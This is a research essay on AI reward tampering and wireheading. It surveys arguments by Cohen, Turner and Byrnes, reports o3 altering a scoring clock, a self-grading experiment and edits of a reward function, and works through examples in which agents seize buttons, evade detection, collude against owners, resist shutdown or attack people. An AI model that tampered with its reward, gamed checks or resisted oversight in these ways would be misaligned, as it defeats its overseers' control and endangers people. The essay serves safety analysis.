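During training, the same write does have an effect. Many training rules subtract the usual return from the latest one, so that only better-than-usual results strengthen the actions that led to them. Suppose the usual return is 60 and the robot, by accident while exploring, writes 100. The training rule treats this as 40 better than usual and makes the write more likely in future. As the robot writes 100 more often, the usual return climbs towards 100 and the advantage of writing shrinks to 0. The reward then no longer changes the weights, and the robot habitually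 writes 100 whenever it can. An agent with an instantaneous solution would have nothing more to gain after one write, whereas this robot repeats the write indefinitely because training made it probable.

The commenter proposed a version of the argument for learning systems, in which the AI directly sets its network's weights to the values they would have after an infinite time of reward. That end point may not be well defined, because it depends on which actions come before the rewards. Under a learning rule that subtracts the usual return, a constant reward also eventually stops changing the weights. Even if the end point is well defined, the AI's policy need not favour it over any other setting of the weights.

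Elsewhere in the same discussion, the commenter more or less conceded the second difficulty. The commenter wrote that the algorithm that adjusts the weights stays unintelligent however clever the network becomes, and that an AI inside the network should not want to press the reward button unless it wants the specific change the reward would make to it. The commenter also doubted that learning systems become rational reward maximizers, except perhaps in theoretical constructions. So the commenter did not apply the claim about instantaneous solutions to every AI trained with rewards.

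At least one trained system has been documented altering how a computer measures time. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by a research organization that tests AI systems, describes how OpenAI's language model o3 interfered with a scoring program's timing so that its own work appeared almost infinitely fast. The clock measured how quickly o3's submitted program ran, not the steps over which the model's rewards were discounted or summed, so this case is very different from wire-clocking.

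According to METR, o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so a system can tamper with a clock without being rewarded for it. METR interprets the cheating as behaviour that earned higher reward in training and carried over to similar tasks. If that is right, we can explain what o3 did without assuming that it sought a stored total or forecast future reward. A trained policy might still have learned to plan for reward. Whether an instantaneous solution exists would then depend on whether the policy plans to obtain a stored number or a continuing stream of reward. We can't tell from the scores alone whether o3 was planning for reward, because a habit of cheating could produce the same tampering.

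## Judging whether the agent would aim at its reward signal

A designer may know that an agent can reach its reward path and that tampering would increase its reward, but still not know whether the agent would tamper to get that reward. Three AI safety researchers disagree about this. Michael Cohen argues that a capable enough planner would end up aiming at the number it receives. Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a trained system without becoming its goal. Steven Byrnes takes a position in between, arguing that a learning agent comes to want whatever noticeable event came just before the reward, such as the press of a button. Much of the disagreement, but not all of it, arises because they are partly talking about different machines.

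### A planner that has to work out what its reward means

The planners in the earlier examples score plans by the reward signal because their designers built them that way. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) studies an idealized agent that must learn its goal from its observations. If people send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that what satisfied them was the sending of the reward itself. According to the paper, no observation can refute this conclusion, and it gives the agent a reason to intervene in the provision of its reward.

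Cohen explains the reasoning with a thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The box removes the usual worry about measuring the wrong thing. But the agent still has to learn where its reward comes from, and at least two models fit:

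- In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box.
- In the proximal model, the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

"Distal" means far from the agent and "proximal" means near it. As long as nothing has come between the camera and the box, the number on the box and the number the camera sees have always matched, so the agent's data can't favour either model. More data of the same kind won't help, but the agent can test the models by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then follows the paper, so the distal model's prediction is false and the agent keeps the proximal model. To get high reward, the agent now has to control what the camera sees.

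Every reward the agent gets passes through the camera, so no experiment could show that the box matters and the camera doesn't. In the office example, the box corresponds to the clean desks and the camera to the input pin.

Whether the experiment is worth its cost depends largely on how far ahead the agent looks. As an illustration, suppose the office robot earns 0.6 a step by cleaning and assigns probability p to the proximal model. It can test the model by bridging the button's contacts for one step. If the proximal model is right, the robot earns 1 at that step and at every later one. If it is wrong, the robot loses one step of cleaning and goes back to work. Testing has the higher expected return when

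p > 0.6(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.6γ)

The robot should test if it assigns the proximal model a probability above about 1.5 percent when γ = 0.99, or above about 43 percent when γ = 0.5.

This leaves out the person, who might catch the robot and shut it down. If that is likely enough, bridging the contacts isn't worth it even for a robot that is already *certain* of the proximal model, as in the earlier comparison of cleaning and tampering. Cohen likewise argues that doing anything that looks bad is a poor way to get long-term reward for agents that aren't capable enough to prevent a shutdown. A designer can therefore learn very little about how a stronger planner would behave from the good behaviour of a weaker one.

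### Which of the assumptions are open to dispute

In the interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for information that is worth the price.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
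4. Experiments are cheap.
5. An agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably gain enough power to stop people from interfering with its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 determine whether the agent would aim at its reward signal, while assumptions 5 and 6 concern whether it would succeed. Cohen himself says where some of the first four fail.

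He has designed an agent that violates assumption 2, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. Assumption 3 probably fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler model than one in which a computer on Earth simulates a chess game and issues the reward. It is also hard to see how the program could test the difference by moving pawns. The assumption is more likely to hold for an agent whose job already requires it to understand cameras and computers, because the proximal model adds little to what it has to represent anyway. Assumption 4 fails for a myopic agent, which cares only about the next few rewards, because an experiment uses up a large part of the time it cares about.

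One of the interviewers suggested that a designer could make assumption 3 fail on purpose by holding up false numbers during training and telling the agent that these don't count. Cohen replied that the agent would need some signal to tell it so, perhaps from another button. The proximal model would then only need the extra condition that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed that button. This would complicate the model but not refute it. Cohen thought it worth investigating whether enough complications of this kind could lead an agent to dismiss the proximal model.

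The interviewers also asked why such a capable agent wouldn't simply change its own code. Cohen answered that even if the agent believed its reward was the content of a memory cell, setting the cell to its maximum would not be enough, because people might shut the machine down the next day. He assumes an agent that maximizes its reward over a long future, so his argument supports the concern that an agent would seize a stream of rewards, but not the instantaneous solution.

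### Turner's case that reward need not become the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects to the assumption that training with reward produces a system that pursues reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. By this definition, a robot that cleans well and collects many presses isn't necessarily a reward optimizer. We would have to see whether it reliably chooses presses without cleaning over cleaning without presses.

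In Turner's main example, a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a trash can, which strengthens habits such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. Suppose the AI later learns that the button has this effect. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press the button again. Turner asks why the AI would want that, since its training so far has only strengthened habits to do with trash, and knowing what the button does doesn't by itself give the AI a motive to press it.

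Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for high reward, so this selection doesn't show that the resulting system will aim at high reward. If the agent gets reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who optimize for it.

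Turner also argues that theorems about reinforcement learning don't show that a real agent would learn to tamper with its reward. The theorems show that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return, which one might expect to include tampering, but they rely on conditions that a real agent won't meet. An AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so a real agent won't necessarily discover that tampering increases its reward. And an agent that already cares about putting trash away would have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would turn the agent into one that no longer does so.

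The evolution example shows that "selected for X" doesn't imply "aims at X", but it doesn't show that aiming at reward is unlikely. Reward is the one thing that every training task has in common. This distinguishes it from the blue walls in Turner's example, which asks why training a robot in a blue room should produce thoughts about reward any more than thoughts about blue walls. The walls stop predicting reward as soon as the robot moves to a green room. Turner concedes something close to this, writing that when there is a broad range of tasks, all of them may strengthen reward-based thinking, while each strengthens its own task-specific habits only narrowly.

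Cohen makes the same point in Hear This Idea. An agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another must learn what counts as success in each game from something it observes, such as the score. It then treats that observation, whatever we call it, as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with the observation. He also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

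Part of the dispute is about wording. Cohen says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent. The rest is about inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to prefer one hypothesis over others that fit its data equally well. Cohen thinks an agent will stick to the task only if it has an enormous bias in that direction. Turner expects ordinary training to produce this bias, because the agent learns to care about trash before it learns anything about the button.

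In a later note, Turner limited his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world. He also accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with every computable model of its environment, would seize its reward, but considers this irrelevant in practice. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, reports that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. One commenter on Turner's essay made the more modest point that reward is the target for agents that plan by optimizing a reward function. That seems right, so the essay offers no reassurance about such planners.

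Turner has since given up one of his 2022 arguments, that a system would learn about reward too late for reward to become its main goal. Large language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

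Even if Turner is right, the hardware isn't necessarily safe, because an agent with no interest in reward can still have a reason to tamper with it. His essay includes a remark by Quintin Pope, another researcher, that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse.

### Wanting the button and ignoring the wire

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, considers a different kind of agent, an actor-critic agent that plans. One part of it proposes plans, and another part, the critic, scores them using a learned value function. Byrnes stresses that the reward function plays no direct part in choosing a plan. It corrects the critic after the agent has acted, which affects later choices. Roughly, such an agent "wants" something if its critic gives high scores to plans that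 lead to it.

The critic's value for something the agent has never tried can therefore differ from the reward the agent would get by trying it. Byrnes gives the example of a highly addictive drug, which many people avoid because they don't want to become addicted, although their brain's reward function would respond strongly if they took it. Their learned values determine whether they take the drug. For the same reason, the reward function can't prevent the agent from carrying out a plan to edit the reward function. Any correction would come after the edit, which Byrnes points out is too late.

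What the agent ends up wanting depends on what it noticed before its rewards arrived. In *Reward button alignment* (Byrnes, 2025), he describes how a developer could deliberately make an agent want a person to press a button:

- The agent first learns a good deal about the world.
- The developer removes other sources of reward, or makes them too weak to compete with the button.
- The agent watches a person press the button, for instance by video, and receives a reward immediately afterwards. A few repetitions should be enough.
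- The person builds up a record of pressing the button when they have promised to.

The agent learns to value the button press because it reliably sees the press just before the reward. Byrnes distinguishes this from wanting the reward itself, just as wanting to eat when hungry differs from wanting eating's effect on the brain. An agent that values the press would probably seize the button if it could. But if a wire runs from the button through a wall, the agent wouldn't necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire.

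In a LessWrong discussion, another participant objected that this balance is very delicate. A rather dumb agent would be content to watch videos of the button being pressed. A somewhat smarter one would care about the actual button, and one only slightly smarter than that would notice the wire behind it, which leads to the agent's own reward circuit. The participant asked why the agent's interest should stop at the button.

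Byrnes answered that the agent isn't making a mistake that more intelligence would correct. It may understand the wiring fully and use similar buttons in its own projects. But it judges the plan to short the wire by its current values, and by those values the plan would destroy what it cares about most and make it stop caring. Similarly, people don't become addicted to a drug by learning how it works. An agent that keeps learning will, however, lose interest in videos, because it will find that no reward follows them.

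The other participant was not fully persuaded, and suggested that people resist drugs because evolution, a learning process outside the individual, gave them an attachment to the real world. On this view, an agent with only its own reinforcement learning would still tend towards wireheading. Byrnes agreed that there is such a tendency once the agent has tried it. This concession is important for a designer because the agent would learn from one accidental short circuit that the wire is as good as the button, through the same continual learning that teaches it that videos are worthless. Byrnes's answer explains why a smarter agent need not go looking for the wire, but it doesn't rule out wireheading in an agent that touches the wire by accident or out of curiosity.

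If Byrnes is right, such an agent won't want the instantaneous solution before it has tried something like it, because it cares about an event in the room rather than a large number in an accumulator.

### What a button-trained agent could do

Byrnes calls reward button alignment a terrible plan, but thinks people will be tempted by it because it could work for a while. The owner can promise to press the button in return for almost any result they can check. In his example, the AI gets $100,000 to start with. If the owner can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account, they will press the button after waiting a year to check for law-breaking or "funny business". This works as long as the AI believes the promise and has no easier way to get the button pressed, even if it doesn't care about the owner's interests.

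The plan fails on that last condition. Byrnes admits that an AI able to make $1 billion on its own could probably also manipulate the owner or steal the button. Better security would delay this. He considers cryptographic reward tokens, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, only marginally better than a button on a wall.

The owner could use the time to ask the AI for a better way of making AI safe, and press the button if the answer is good. Byrnes sees two ways this could go wrong. The AI might produce a plan that convinces the owner but doesn't work, which is a real danger because human experts already disagree about which plans are good. Or it might find that seizing the button is easier than solving the problem. The owner could have two copies of the AI argue for and against a plan, and reward whichever was more convincing. But both copies would gain from controlling the buttons,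 so they would have reason to cooperate against the owner.

Byrnes also considers hiding the button. After the agent sends an email, the developers pause it, score the email, and resume the agent with the reward delivered directly. To the agent, the reward arrives as it sends the email, so it sees no button press that it could come to value. This is closer to Turner's trash example, and one reader of the post asked why it wouldn't produce an agent that values good work. Byrnes replied that the agent would probably come to value *seeming* to do the task, because the developers can only reward what they notice. The agent might therefore learn to see getting caught, rather than misbehaving, as bad.

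In the same discussion, Byrnes explained why he doesn't think his post contradicts Turner's essay. Turner denies that an AI will inevitably want someone to press the button, whereas Byrnes claims that a developer can make an AI want this by following the right steps. Byrnes added that Turner was probably thinking mostly of model-free training.

### Experiments with language models

David Africa and Hans Ting ran a simple test of what happens when a language model controls its own reward, which they report in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. They compared three arrangements:

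| Arrangement | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from letting the grade set the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, it learned to give them nearly full marks. The reward rose to about 0.95, while accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed around 0.05. In the control arrangement, which used external grading, reward and accuracy were both around 0.20.

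Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summarization, it was about 0.55 in Honest and 0.92 in Selfgrade. The models were thus already very overconfident about their summaries when the grade earned them no reward, and the incentive made this much worse. In the sentiment task, inflation under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is more attractive when a task is ambiguous, but the measure itself may account for some of the difference. A grade cannot exceed 1, so inflation cannot exceed 1 minus the accuracy. Mistral's arithmetic accuracy in Selfgrade was still 0.75, so its inflation on that task could be at most 0.25.

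These results don't show that the models were aiming at reward. They were trained with REINFORCE, one of the model-free methods that Turner's essay covers, and every Selfgrade round required the model to state a grade. Whenever it happened to state a high one, training strengthened that behaviour. The office robot would be in the same position if its job included touching the wire at every step. Turner's account predicts this outcome as readily as Cohen's does. The experiment does show how quickly training can reinforce tampering that a model already does, but not whether a model would search for a kind of tampering it had never tried. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might resist grade inflation, or exploit it more subtly.

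A short proof shows when the agent has an incentive to tamper. If a tampering action is always available and always yields a reward of 1, while honest work yields at most r on average, where r is below 1, then tampering now beats working now by at least 1 − r, whatever the discount factor. Myopia undermines Cohen's argument by making experiments less worthwhile, but it doesn't remove this incentive, because the tampering action needs no preparation. But the proof describes the best policy, which training doesn't always find.

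An older experiment came closer to testing whether a model would move on to a kind of tampering it hadn't practised. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tried to lead Anthropic's model Claude by stages from milder forms of gaming to editing its own reward function. Claude edited the function in far less than 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this in his favour, and it does support his view of what such a model usually does. It should reassure a designer less, because training can make even a rare edit common if the edit increases the reward.

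### Telling which case applies

The designer should start with the software that chooses the agent's actions. If it predicts the future reward signal and maximizes the total, Cohen's argument applies, and the designer should find out how far ahead the agent plans and whether its model of the world could include the reward path. If a learned critic scores the plans, the designer should look at what the agent could perceive just before each reward in training. Whatever that was, such as a button, a person's face or a message that all tests have passed, probably needs the most protection. For a trained policy without an explicit planner, the most useful evidence is whether the training record includes any attempt that touched the reward path and was followed by a higher reward.

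It also matters whether the agent is still learning. *Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes agents with a training cut-off, which only choose actions after deployment, from continual learners, which keep learning from feedback as they act. For an agent with a cut-off, the training record is complete. A continual learner with no tampering in its record could still start to seek control of its reward signal after first tampering with it by accident, so the designer would have to keep checking.

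Code and records won't settle whether a policy that may have learned to plan would aim at its reward signal. Turner's definition suggests testing this directly by making the agent choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. In the office example, the designer could let the robot learn that the button is disconnected and see whether it still cleans. The designer could then leave the contacts exposed while the desks are dirty and see whether the robot cleans or uses the contacts to get reward. One such choice proves little, and Turner has since proposed that an agent should count as a reward optimizer only if it picks the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks. He also warns against relying on a language model's written reasoning, because "to get higher reward" may just mean "to do well".

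A planner that expects to be caught may pass this test as well. The designer could therefore repeat the test while varying how likely detection appears to be. If the agent tampers more often when detection seems less likely, it is probably weighing the consequences, whereas tampering out of habit should depend less on the risk. But like a trip wire, the comparison fails once the agent can tell a staged opportunity from a real one.

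## Predicting what the agent does once it has the reward

If an agent aims at its reward and has gained control of it, the danger to everyone else depends on what it does next. Participants in the LessWrong threads behind the 2013 claim made three predictions. The agent might stop functioning, take its reward button somewhere remote and bother nobody, or remove everyone who could interfere and keep gathering resources to protect the reward.

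### An agent that cannot rank its actions

In the discussion about the taped-down button, one participant expected a thorough hack to "effectively lobotomize" the agent. If the reward function returns the largest number the machine can hold whatever happens, no action scores higher than any other, so the agent can't plan. A good model of itself would help only before the change, because this kind of agent plans with its reward function. The commenter who made the 2013 claim similarly pictured the AI overwriting one intermediate result after another until its hardware no longer works.

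Another participant thought this might explain why animals have more complicated motives than a pure reward maximizer, since natural selection would quickly eliminate creatures that settled into constant bliss. Someone replied that most animals aren't very good at hacking their own reward systems, and that heroin addicts do exist.

The grid world in *AIXIjs* fits the prediction well. Once the agent has stepped on the special tile, it gets the same huge reward at every step whichever way it moves, so it has no reason to prefer one direction to another. But the demonstration has no owner who might unplug the agent. In an office with such an owner, a robot gets the same reward for every action while it is running, but 0 once it is unplugged. A planner can therefore still rank its plans by how likely each one is to get it unplugged.

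A constant reward makes an agent inert only if the tampering also wrecks its planning, as it would if the robot replaced the code that compares its plans. If the robot can foresee that the person will then find it helpless and switch it off, it has a reason to avoid this damage. It would do better to hold the input pin at the voltage that means "pressed" and leave its planning intact, or to build its defences before altering the code.

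Even a truly indifferent agent may keep acting. When every action has the same score, software typically picks the first one on its list or one at random, which might make a cleaning robot drive into a wall. That is a hazard, but a person doesn't have to outwit the robot to deal with it.

### Hiding from a threat or removing it

The participant who proposed the trip to intergalactic space argued that a button-pressing AI has no real rivals, so it has no reason to provoke anyone once it has the button.

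Another participant objected that the AI would "obviously" need to eliminate any agent with more than a 0.00001 percent chance of taking the button away. The objector argued that people may be slow and stupid next to a superintelligence, but they have just shown that they can create one, and the next one might try to take the button. The objector added that more resources would always be useful, because controlling them keeps the button pressed for longer. A sceptic replied that the AI should compare the risk of hiding with the risk of attacking, since a war might waste resources it would need later. The objector answered that a superintelligence would run essentially no risk in fighting humans and would gain more resources from conquest than it used up, and the sceptic conceded the point.

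In another thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, described how such an AI might get that far. A reward button works well as long as the AI can't outwit the person who presses it. Later the AI has a motive to claim that the button has made it moral, and later still it turns all available matter into "reward-button circuitry". A participant in that thread explained this behavior by pointing out that the input pin stays high only until somebody turns the AI off, so the AI needs infrastructure to maintain the pin and has to stop people from damaging that infrastructure.

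Some illustrative numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the office robot holds its button down and earns 1 at every step, and there is a chance q at each step that somebody unplugs it for good. Its expected return is

V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − q))

With γ = 0.99 and q = 0.1 percent, this gives the earlier figure of about 91 instead of 100, so removing the threat is worth about 9. The benefit depends heavily on how patient the agent is:

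| Discount factor | Return with no threat | Return with a 0.1% risk per step | Share lost to the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.998 | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 909 | 91% |

Suppose the robot with γ = 0.99 can stay, leave or attack. Leaving cuts the risk to 0.001 percent per step, and the robot loses no reward by leaving because it takes the button with it. Its return from leaving is about 99.9. An attack removes the risk if it succeeds and ends with the robot's immediate shutdown if it fails. Attacking beats staying if it fails less than about 9 percent of the time, but it beats leaving only if it fails less than about 0.1 percent of the time. If the people left behind might build a rival that comes looking for the robot, raising the risk after leaving to 0.01 percent per step, attacking beats leaving if it fails less than about 1 percent of the time.

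The sceptic therefore made the right comparison, and its result depends on the agent's abilities. Withdrawal suits an agent that can escape but isn't confident of winning a fight. As the agent gets stronger, an attack is less likely to fail, and the defensive prediction is more likely to be correct. That prediction also matches Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that an advanced agent has an incentive to intervene in the provision of its reward.

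The argument about resources requires an agent that is strong and also hardly discounts future reward. Only such an agent would reorganize a galaxy to protect its button. At one step per second, everything after the first hour adds less than a trillionth of a point to this robot's return of 100. The robot therefore has no use for a power supply that lasts into the distant future, but at every step it has a strong reason to care about anyone who could reach the plug in the next few minutes.

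*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives some formal support for the defensive prediction. It simulates agents in a toy universe where they build petrol or electric cars, and an agent can create a successor with a different reward function. If the change raises the successor's reward for electric cars but petrol cars still earn more, the successor keeps building petrol cars. If the change makes the two rewards equal, the successor might build either, so the agent avoids making it because the outcome scores lower by its original reward function. The agent also has an incentive to block any physical process that would corrupt that function, even though nobody gave it self-protection as a goal.

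This incentive leads the agent to protect whichever function it uses to score its plans. Before any tampering, that gives it a reason to leave the function alone. But if the agent somehow starts planning with an altered function, the same incentive would lead it to protect that function from repair.

### The value of making sure

An agent may still have something to protect after its reward reaches its maximum. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a modest goal doesn't lead an agent to stop. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, gives his example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it always gains more from becoming more certain that there are ten than from doing nothing. Bostrom calls the danger "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal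 at our expense.

The same reasoning applies to a machine that scores its plans by a stored total with a cap of 100. If the machine has written 100 and is certain that this settled its score, it gains nothing by removing a threat. If instead it is only 99.9 percent sure that the write worked, and a failed write leaves 0, its expected total is 99.9 and it can still gain 0.1. The machine has no other goal that competes with this gain, whereas a person with other things to do would find it too small to bother with. To pursue it, the machine could read the memory cell again, build a second computer to check the first, or look for flaws in its own understanding of the hardware.

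Only a risk to the total itself can outweigh the gain. If a plan would raise the machine's confidence to 99.99 percent, the machine will carry it out unless the plan has more than about a 0.09 percent chance of ruining everything. That rules out some reckless plans for a weak agent but very little for a strong one. According to a book summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the argument concerns an AI with a decisive strategic advantage over all other intelligences, and Bostrom thinks there could also be many benign ways for an AI to fail.

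The reading-group summary also quotes a different view from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that stories of AI conquest project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Being smart, he writes, isn't the same as wanting something. That is a fair objection to anyone who assumes that a clever machine will crave power, but the calculation above needs only a number, a small doubt and a rule that picks the plan with the highest score. A better way to block the argument is to change one of these. The summary mentions risk-averse preferences, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil, all of which can make it less attractive to devote a lot of resources to certainty.

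A participant in an Alignment Forum discussion suggested that the machine might find it easier to remove its doubt by editing its own probabilities, and asked why an AI that is going to wirehead would stop early. Another replied that the AI would judge the edit by its current expectations, and so would see no improvement from it. The first participant then described an exception, in which an agent doesn't know it is part of its own environment. Such an agent might notice that its reward is high whenever a certain number in a program is high, and accidentally disable itself by changing the number without recognizing the program as itself.

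### When an instant solution leaves the agent harmless

The commenter's hopeful scenario therefore requires more than access to the accumulator. The agent must also score its plans by a stored total, and that total must have a maximum.

The scoring also has to be over, or safe from interference. Suppose a person reads the total at the end of the month, and each day there is a 0.1 percent chance that somebody notices the false entry and sets it to 0. Over 30 days, the expected total falls from 100 to about 97, so the agent can gain about 3 points by protecting its entry until the total is read. If it can also change the clock that determines when scoring happens, it can avoid the wait by making scoring happen immediately.

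The agent must also either be completely certain, which no agent that learns from evidence should be, or ignore small improvements in certainty. In practice, a designer could hope only for the second.

The agent can also cause harm before it writes to its reward accumulator. If the accumulator is in a locked building, the agent may have to deceive or injure people to reach it, even if it would switch off afterwards. It may also leave behind a program that keeps acting after it stops. One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion imagined an AI that gains access to an outside computer before it has access to itself. That AI writes a second program to keep current flowing in a wire inside the first AI. Even if the first AI then destroys itself, the second program would dig the burnt circuit boards out of the trash and devote everything it can get to powering and protecting them.

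A planner that adds up its predicted rewards never meets these conditions, because at every step it still has a full return to lose. The calculation may not apply to a trained policy. A robot with a habit of writing 100 will defend the accumulator only if training has also strengthened defensive behaviour or taught it to plan.

### Reward as relief

All these numbers depend on reward being something good, so that an agent misses out if it is switched off. The 2013 commenter pointed out that a button press might instead stop an itch or a pain, in which case a drive to stay in existence doesn't follow. The other side agreed, but added that anyone who comes across a reward maximizer should still expect it to protect itself. The commenter explained that maximizers that didn't protect themselves wouldn't be around to see.

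In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent that maximizes its expected return treats death exactly as it would treat being stuck forever in a state with a reward of 0. Nobody has to program this value in, because the return is a sum of rewards and death adds no more terms to it.

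Whether 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards. For an agent that knows how its environment works, Martin and colleagues prove two results:

- If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above 0.
- If rewards are always negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one is available.

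This is surprising because adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change which plan is best. It does here because a dead agent doesn't receive the constant. If a designer shifts the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, death goes from the worst possible outcome to the best, unless the designer also gives death an explicit reward that shifts by the same amount.

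Subtracting 1 from each of the office robot's rewards changes the threat calculation. The robot now gets −1 at every step without a press and 0 at every step with one. Holding the button forever and being unplugged both have a return of 0, so the robot gains nothing by guarding the plug. But its return would still fall if somebody took the button and left it running. If the chance of this is 0.1 percent per step, holding the button has an expected return of about −9. The robot could get back to 0 by removing the threat or, probably much more easily, by switching itself off.

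Shutdown may not be safe, because a robot that expects its owner to switch it on again has a reason to make this impossible, and it might do so by wrecking the hardware or stopping the owner. Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a trip wire, since an AI would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself further. They add that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

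Their results also suggest that a learning agent can come to underestimate its risk of death, because it can't learn from dying and counts every risk it survives as evidence that there was no risk. For example, suppose the robot starts out thinking that a 0.1 percent risk of death per step and no risk at all are equally likely. After surviving 1,000 steps, it gives the risk a probability of about 27 percent, and after 5,000 steps less than 1 percent, even if the risk is real. The robot would therefore put less and less effort into removing threats, but only if it exposes itself to them. An agent that has always guarded its plug gets no evidence about what happens if it stops, so it could go on believing that it would die. The theorems concern idealized agents that no computer can run, and Martin and colleagues warn that real ones may behave differently.

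### Relying on wireheading as a safety device

Some people have seen the prediction that the agent will become inert as good news. A 2019 post on the Alignment Forum started from the "Lebowski theorem", which holds that a superintelligent AI won't attempt any task harder than hacking its own reward function. If so, an AI that can reach its reward has no need to become more intelligent, and a hackable reward offers some protection. In what its author marked as the most speculative part, the post suggested that research that makes tampering harder might remove this protection, so moderate progress in AI safety could be more dangerous than very little.

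One critic argued that the valve doesn't work if the AI protects its hacked reward. If the AI leaves the reward unprotected, the developers have a useless machine, so they shut it down and try another design, which will probably still be unsafe. The author clarified that the argument was about systems that tamper early in training, before they become superintelligent. The critic found this more sensible than the original claim, but expected developers to protect the reward anyway, because they want an AI that does something other than hack it.

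That seems to me the decisive problem with the valve, because each failure teaches the developers to put the reward further out of reach.

 

The agent that finally gets past the protections is then the one most able to defeat them. One participant agreed that the builder would probably just try another design. In the best outcome this participant could describe, the builder keeps adding obstacles until the AI kills the builder and wireheads itself, hopefully without killing everyone else. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a later question on LessWrong, likewise predicts that advanced AIs would usually "brick" themselves and that developers would need safeguards to get any further, but that these safeguards get flimsier as the agent gets more intelligent.

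A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed using wireheading to contain an AI. Its author imagines an AI that collapses all future reward into the present and so loses any concept of a next moment. Such an AI couldn't plan, carry out a multi-step operation or protect its future self. Developers could recognize this state because the AI would stop responding to sequences of inputs. The author argues that a dangerous AI couldn't fake this state, because faking it requires the sequential processing that the state eliminates.

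The author admits that current hardware offers no obvious way to produce this state. A computer has a clock register but no experience of time that could collapse. Corrupting the clock crashes the machine. Making the AI value the future less still leaves it running in sequence. Locking it into a loop of high reward produces the silence, but gives the AI something extremely valuable to protect. Stretching time doesn't help either, because if each tick counts as a thousand years, the next tick is worth even more.

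The proposed test is also flawed because it measures whether the AI responds, and an AI that is still planning can choose not to. Faking unresponsiveness requires sequential processing, but the developers can't tell from a lack of response whether any is happening.

More recent proposals don't rely on the AI disabling itself. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers give a reward-seeking AI nearly all the reward it wants, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. In its main example, after each task the developers calculate a weight update using a reward of 1, but don't apply the update to the model in use. They add a small bonus for good work so that the AI keeps trying.

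This changes the threat calculation by raising the reward the AI gets without attempting a takeover. If the office robot earns 0.6 a step for honest work, trying to seize the button has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is more than 60 percent, assuming the attempt takes no time and failure leaves the robot with nothing. The AI in the example won't trade a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1 percent chance of ending in 0. If it is 95 percent confident that the developers will keep providing its reward, it has reason to attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is above about 94 percent.

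Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes that, if training is going to produce some unintended motive, developers should try to make it a benign kind of reward-seeking that they can satisfy. The aim is to reduce the chance of a worse motive, such as a long-term desire for power.

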